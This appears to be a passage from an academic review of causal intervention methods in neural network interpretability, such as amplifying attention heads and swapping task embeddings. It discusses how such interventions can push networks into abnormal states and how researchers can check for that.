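In all these experiments, the changed vector may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. A drop in performance could then reflect general damage instead of the loss of the property under study. For example, when Yang and colleagues moderately amplified the heads for the programming language Python, a model that had been writing JavaScript switched to Python 90% of the time. When they amplified the heads more strongly, the model only repeated the word "Python".

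A successful intervention can also mislead, because it may work through pathways that are normally dormant, as in work by Makelov and colleagues that Nadaf cites. The model can then respond to a vector without ordinarily using anything like it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that overwriting an activation may also erase information the model needs, but they had similar difficulties with the counting tasks when they added vectors instead.

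Swapping one task's embedding for another is the change least likely to put the network in conditions unlike its training, because every row of the embedding table was used in training. The combination of embedding and input may still be new, as when a robot receives the embedding of a task for a different body. The risk is greater for midpoints between embeddings and for vectors with a direction removed. Researchers can check whether later activations stay within the range seen in ordinary runs, and compare the drop in performance with that from random changes of the same size.

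Another remedy is to include the altered embeddings in training. Nam and colleagues trained their network to predict no features when every task unit is zero, so removing the whole embedding produces an input the network was trained on. Partly masked embeddings were not part of the training. Training with randomly masked embeddings would address this, but it would also change the network under study, perhaps by making it depend less on any single unit.
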